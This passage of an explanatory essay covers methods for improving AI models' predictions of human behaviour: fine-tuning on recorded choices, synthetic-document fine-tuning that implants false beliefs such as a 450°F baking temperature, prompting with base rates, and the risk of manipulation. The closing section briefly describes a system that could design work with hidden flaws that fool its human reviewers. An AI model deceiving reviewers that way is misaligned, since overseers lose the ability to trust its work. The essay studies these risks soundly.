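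The contest used multiple-choice questions, on which random guesses would sometimes be right. A score of zero suggests that the copying versions no longer gave usable answers to such questions. Fine-tuning changes weights that a model's other abilities also depend on, and training only on people's recorded answers does nothing to preserve those abilities. The comparing versions kept more of them but did worse on the spread of ratings. Some of the gap with the general-purpose models may have existed before the fine-tuning, because Centaur and Socrates started from older or smaller models.

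### Why training helps more with groups than with individuals

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B themselves, on a broader mix of data. They used 649,394 examples from economic games, personality questionnaires and research papers, and kept the test data separate. Predictions of how a population's responses are spread improved by 46% to 63%, but predictions about individuals improved by only 4.0% to 12.3%.

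The difference arises because a model can learn how common each choice is without learning who makes it. Suppose again that 70 of 100 people take the $45 and 30 take the coin toss, and that a model predicts the $45 for everyone, which is right for 70 of them. If training teaches it the correct proportions and nothing else, it will predict the toss for 30 people picked at random. It will then match the population perfectly, but on average it will be right about only 58 individuals:

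9 correct predictions of the toss + 49 correct predictions of the $45 = 58

To get back to 70, the model would have to pick 30 people of whom half actually take the toss. That requires information about those people, which more examples of other people's choices can't fully replace. The fine-tuned models improved on both measures, so they probably learned something about who makes each choice as well as how common each choice is.

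The test data came from the same kinds of games and the same questionnaire as much of the training data, so the gains might be smaller for decisions that the training didn't cover, such as whether a patient will take a medicine. Kolluri and colleagues tested their models on studies they had left out of the training, which makes their results more reassuring.

More accurate predictions also don't show that a model has learned what people want. A model trained on the snacking employee's behaviour would learn to predict the snack, but the impossibility result on inferring goals from behaviour would still apply.

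### Training on documents that state a fact

Developers can also try to teach a model a general fact about people directly. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they train it on thousands of invented documents that treat a claim as true. Slocum and colleagues used the method in three steps:

1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true.
2. A language model planned, wrote and revised a wide range of documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters.
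3. They fine-tuned the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.

One of the researchers' 24 false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how deeply the model had absorbed this, they asked it to write software for an oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, all of which depend on the temperature. They also told it that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the claim.

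Models trained on the documents usually applied the claim in related tasks and, unlike models that had only read it in a prompt, defended it when challenged. Training on documents was less reliable for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A third method, which directly edits the weights that link a subject to a fact, generally worked poorly.

These tests covered subjects such as baking, physics and golf, so they don't show whether the method would change a model's general expectations of people. A true claim about people should in some ways be easier to teach, because it doesn't contradict the rest of the model's training data. But the documents would have to change the model's predictions as well as what it can recite.

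The documents would also have to describe how much people vary. If every document describes people as avoiding risk, the model might make a new error and predict that everyone takes the $45. Documents that report how many people chose each option, at many different payoffs, would probably work better. Developers could then check the model's predictions for gambles not in the documents.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, that models trained this way on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. As an alternative, they trained one model to believe whatever appears in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, each preceded by the fact it was based on.

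The researchers then gave the model new false facts and counted how often it acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. The original model did so 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, but it gave up the new beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained on a single fact did.

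A designer could update a figure about human behaviour in such a model without further training. This is also a risk, because the model would accept a wrong figure just as readily.

### Putting information about people in the prompt

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can use a prompt to tell it about the people it has to predict. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps its other abilities. The review *Simulating Human Participants with Large Language Models* distinguishes prompts that assign a persona, which researchers use to simulate individuals, from prompts with a few examples, which they use to predict the opinions of groups.

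The best-supported approach is to give the system information about the particular person. Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted 30.7% of people's questionnaire ratings from demographic details such as age and country, and 49.0% from their other answers. Every general-purpose model in BehaviorBench improved by 13 to 19 percentage points with the same change. This information corrects the model's expectations of that person only.

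Demographic details and personas are less reliable. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma tested models in games where one player decides how much money to share. Giving a model a human identity did not make it behave like a person, and the effects varied between models and prompts without a clear pattern. When Yan and colleagues described different kinds of players to GPT-4.1, a formula based on stereotypes about warmth and competence predicted its expectations well. A demographic detail may therefore introduce a prejudice along with any useful information.

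For errors about people in general, a prompt can state a *base rate*, which is how common a choice is in the population, or give examples of real choices. If a model updated its expectations by Bayes' rule, as in the formula that Yan and colleagues use, the effect of the examples would be

new expectation = (w × old expectation + n × share observed) / (w + n)

where n is the number of choices in the prompt and w is the number of choices that the model's old expectation is worth. Suppose a model expects 5% of people to take the $45, when 70% really do, and w is 20. After 20 representative examples it would expect 37.5%, and after 180 it would expect 63.5%. A few examples may therefore not be enough to overcome a strong expectation. Language models don't follow the formula exactly, so a designer would need to measure the effect.

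A base rate also applies only to the situation it describes. Knowing that 70% of people take $45 over the coin toss doesn't reveal how many would take $30. Someone who wants predictions for other amounts should give the model data on several of them and hold some data back to test it.

Prompts can change a model's attitude without giving it any evidence. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that telling models they were philosophers or AI agents did not change their views of how good or safe the world is. But a 171-word text about mindfulness and care for others made the models rate the world as safer and more alive, and made them less likely to say that people have an innate tendency towards evil. The text contains no data on how people behave, so any gain in accuracy would be luck.

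### Would a more accurate system be better at manipulating people?

A system with an accurate view of people's mistakes can be used to help them or to exploit them. Suppose someone plans to save money but tends to spend it when they see an offer. A savings app could move the money out of reach on payday, and a shop could send them an offer an hour before the transfer.

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that developers of advanced AI should be cautious about systems that model people, and that researchers should put more work into systems that don't. One of their reasons is that modeling people makes a system's work harder to check. If a system with no model of people designs a bridge, an engineer's approval is independent evidence that the bridge is sound. If the system can predict what engineers approve of, it may have found a flawed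 design that looks sound to them.

The usual reply is that a system also needs a model of how people err to help them. An assistant with no model of temptation will keep ordering snacks for an employee who is trying to give them up, and a system with no model of what its raters overlook may learn to produce work with hidden flaws.

Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the task. A system that designs bridges or proves theorems may not need to know much about people, so leaving that knowledge out does little harm. But a chatbot that gives advice needs it, and will already have learned a great deal about people from its training text. Keeping the chatbot's expectations inaccurate would be a poor safeguard, because it would also make its honest advice worse.

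Limiting a system's information about each individual may work better. In BehaviorBench, a person's own answers improved predictions about that person far more than demographic details did. If a company kept such records out of its sales system, the system would be less able to target one customer's weaknesses, but it could still use the general information that customers tend to avoid risk.

This wouldn't prevent persuasion aimed at large groups, which requires knowing only how people respond on average. A model that can forecast which of two charity letters will raise more money can also forecast which of two misleading advertisements will sell more. Developers would have to restrict what the system may do with its forecasts and test whether it changes people's minds in ways those people wouldn't accept if they understood what was happening.

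Such tests need to run for long enough, because a brief change in someone's views is hard to distinguish from outward agreement. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether language models' influence on people's moral views can last for weeks. Someone who agrees with a chatbot to end an argument may still hold their original view the next day, so researchers who stop testing when the conversation ends could mistake politeness for manipulation.
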